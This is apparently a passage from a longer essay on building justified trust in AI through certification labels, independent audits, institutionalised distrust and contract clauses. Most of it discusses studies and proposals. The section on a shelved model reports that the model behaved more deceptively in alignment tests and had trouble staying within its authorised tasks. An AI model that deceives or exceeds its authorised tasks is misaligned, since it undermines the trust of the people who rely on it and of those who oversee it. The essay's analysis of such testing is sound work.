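Certificates affect the public mainly through labels, and experiments show that labels raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 Swiss adults to imagine AI in one high-stakes situation, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes situation, such as planning a route. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same situations again, assuming the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in low-stakes ones. Because everyone rated the AI without the label first, some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their second rating.

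The experiment did not vary how good the AI was, so it cannot show whether labels raise trust only where a system deserves it, but there is some reason to worry that they do not. In 12 interviews before the survey, people noticed that the label did not cover accuracy, and some feared that it could lead to "blind trust". The label's reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving right answers. Only two of the 12 interviewees had understood "fair user interaction" in the scheme's sense. Yet in the survey the label raised the typical participant's trust in every situation, including medical diagnosis, where accuracy is especially important.

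Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a three-level traffic-light label that supposedly showed how far a product met the EU expert group's seven requirements. One hundred people in Germany and Austria saw pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of which carried the label. Participants' trust and their intention to use the product both rose with the level on the label. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. People who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between high and low levels.

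Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, and the products had no features to assess, so participants' trust followed lights that carried no information about the products. A red light lowered trust, which a label given only to good products cannot do directly. That is encouraging for an honest certifier, but equally so for a dishonest one, whose labels could change trust without reflecting the products' quality.

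Participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow light. If buyers outside the experiment do the same, makers of poor products will have a good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, since a red light would reduce their sales and an unlabelled product looks average. Buyers could treat a missing label as a bad sign, but they cannot tell a company that would fail from one that has not applied. Legislators who want red lights to appear on products would probably have to make the label compulsory.

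To find out whether labels produce warranted trust, researchers would need real systems of known and differing quality, including some with labels they did not deserve. Participants would have to use the systems long enough to discover the mistakes. If their trust in the label then fell, they would be responding to those mistakes and not only to the label's coloured light.

### The 2026 case for independent certification

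*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, makes the fullest recent case for certification. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad offer less for all of them. Suppose a good tool is worth €100,000 to a hospital and a bad one €40,000, and half the tools are good. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most €70,000. If a good tool costs €80,000 to make, its vendor will leave the market or lower the tool's quality.

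Investors have a similar difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Voluntary disclosure helps less than it might, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that publish little.

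The paper's remedy is a certificate with several tiers. Independent assessors would examine the system as people actually use it, including the organisation around it, and the higher tiers would require evidence that it benefits those it affects. Certifiers would have to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and someone would periodically check that they reached consistent results. According to the paper, companies would take part for commercial reasons, as happened with SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing data security that spread because business customers began to demand it.

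The diagnosis is convincing, but most of the evidence for the remedy comes from other industries. The spread of SOC 2 shows that customers can make a certificate almost compulsory, but not that certified companies became safer. The proposed lowest tier would use evidence that many responsible organisations already produce, such as risk registers and test results. That keeps it affordable, but documents are also the easiest evidence for a careless company to imitate. The higher tiers are more promising, because a vendor with a bad diagnostic tool would struggle to produce an independent trial in which patients did better.

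The paper also considers the objection that regulation has more authority than a voluntary certificate. It replies that law sets the minimum but often arrives after a market has formed, so certifiers can start sooner. This reply is reasonable as long as companies do not use an early, lenient certificate to argue against a stricter law.

### A company that shelves its own model

Companies can also provide evidence of trustworthiness by doing something costly. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Tests are informative only if models can fail them, and the decision showed both that a model could fail OpenAI's tests and that failure could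 stop a release. This made it better evidence than a promise to put safety first.

However, a costly act is informative only if a careless company would have been less likely to do it. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers would have disliked both faults, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held it back. The decision would be clearer evidence of concern for safety if the faults had harmed only non-customers, or if outsiders could compare the test results with a standard published beforehand.

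A decision about one model also does not show that the next is safe. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the earlier decision gave users some reason to think the new model had faced a real test, but no measure of how often it would be wrong about their own work.

### Building distrust into institutions

Anyone who relies on an auditor has to ask who checks the auditor, and then who checks the checker. In his 1998 essay *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust*, the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that societies should encourage trust between people while building distrust into their institutions. He proposed arranging the guardians in a circle, where each watches the others, so that nobody has to be the final guardian. For AI, the circle might consist of a regulator who repeats some of the auditors' tests, journalists who examine the regulator, and courts that hear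 complaints about all of them.

Johann Laux has applied the idea to the people who oversee AI systems. According to *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, he draws on democratic checks and balances and would build scepticism and verification into the rules, on the assumption that people and systems will sometimes fail. The paper calls trust backed by such vigilance "watchful trust". An organisation that works this way does not have to decide in advance whether its staff or software are trustworthy, as long as it makes sure that someone will find out if they are not.

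*Healthy distrust in AI systems* argues that some distrust should remain even after a perfect audit. Its example is a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies certified that the system met every requirement, a customer could reasonably distrust it because the insurer profits if the estimates are too high. She might also object to a machine making such a decision at all. An assessor could address the first concern by testing for overestimates, but the second can't be resolved by testing the system.

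The paper draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which reach them from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the system, while the customer faces a danger. In Luhmann's terms, it makes little sense to ask the customer for trust, because she didn't make the decision, though she can still question the institution that did.

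Laux and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Naomi Scheman, argue that people who have faced discrimination have particular reason for distrust. Such distrust can be a sound reading of the evidence. If an auditor certified the benefits software because it wrongly holds only 2% of valid claims, that would reassure a claimant who had not moved, but not a recent mover, whose risk is 11%. People whose higher risk has often been hidden by an average have good reason to expect this to happen again. An official who responded with a campaign about the certificate would be asking them to ignore what they had learned.

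Distrust is useful to an institution only if people can express it safely. A claimant should be able to ask for a caseworker's decision without losing her place in the queue, and a caseworker should be able to report a fault without risking her job. The office also has to keep the complaints in one file. Suppose the software wrongly holds some valid claims, and half of the people affected complain. About 55% of the complaints will then come from recent movers, who make up a tenth of claimants. Anyone who read the whole file would see a reason to check how the software treats movers, even if no auditor had thought of testing them separately.

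### The cost of standing suspicion

A critic could object that permanent suspicion also does harm. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* acknowledges that distrust helps people notice false information but also inclines them to reject what is true, which is why the psychologist Ruth Mayo calls it a "double-edged sword". It also cites Thielmann and Hilbig's argument that a lasting belief in other people's bad intentions is one cause of conspiracy thinking. People who distrust a good system lose its benefits, and others can exploit their suspicion. For example, a company that has failed an audit can attack the auditor's motives, or a competitor can spread doubt about a sound product.

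Braithwaite's distinction provides most of the reply. The aim is to make suspicion part of certain people's jobs so that everyone else needs less of it. A patient can be at ease in a hospital that pays someone to doubt the diagnostic tool. Mayo suggests that people pause before accepting or rejecting a message and ask whether it is accurate. She notes that this helps only those who already know something about the subject, which is another reason to leave much of the doubting to specialists.

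Challenges still cost money to review. Suppose a review costs the benefits office €50, and a wrongful hold costs a family €400 in late fees and borrowing. Reviews are then worthwhile if more than one challenge in eight succeeds. If a hostile group sent in thousands of baseless challenges, the success rate would fall below that, and families with real grievances would wait longer. The office could protect itself by asking each person for a specific reason and putting claims with rent due first. It should not make it harder for everyone to complain, because complaints would then fall whether or not the software had improved.

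### A trust-raising clause, rewritten

The UK government's 2025 roadmap states that "assurance can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". It does not specify whose confidence, in which systems or for what tasks, or what should follow a bad result. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool could replace it with this clause in the contract:

> The assessor will certify a named version of the tool for a named task and patient group, and will identify the company responsible for it. The company will publish every assessment within 30 days, including any the tool fails. Each year the hospital will test how often its radiologists follow the tool's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The hospital will count a wider gap between the two rates as success, even if the radiologists use the tool less. If the tool falls below the certified standard, the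 assessor will suspend the certificate, the company will tell all users within two days, and the hospital will stop using the tool for that task until it passes a new assessment.

The duty to publish failures stops a company from trying one assessor after another until one passes its tool. If a bad tool has a 30% chance of passing each independent assessment, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three. A hospital would be badly misled if it saw only the pass, but could judge the tool for itself if it saw all three results.

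The gap between the two rates measures calibration, and a campaign to raise confidence cannot easily widen it. In the example of a person answering 100 questions with an AI system's help, the campaign to raise her trust cut the gap from 21 percentage points to 5, while the course widened it to 54.

The certified standard is the hardest part of the clause to set. Patients will be exposed to a bad tool if it is too low, but the hospital may have to switch off a tool that still finds tumours its radiologists would miss if it is too high. The hospital should therefore compare its radiologists' results with and without the tool, and set the standard no lower than the point where the tool stops helping them.
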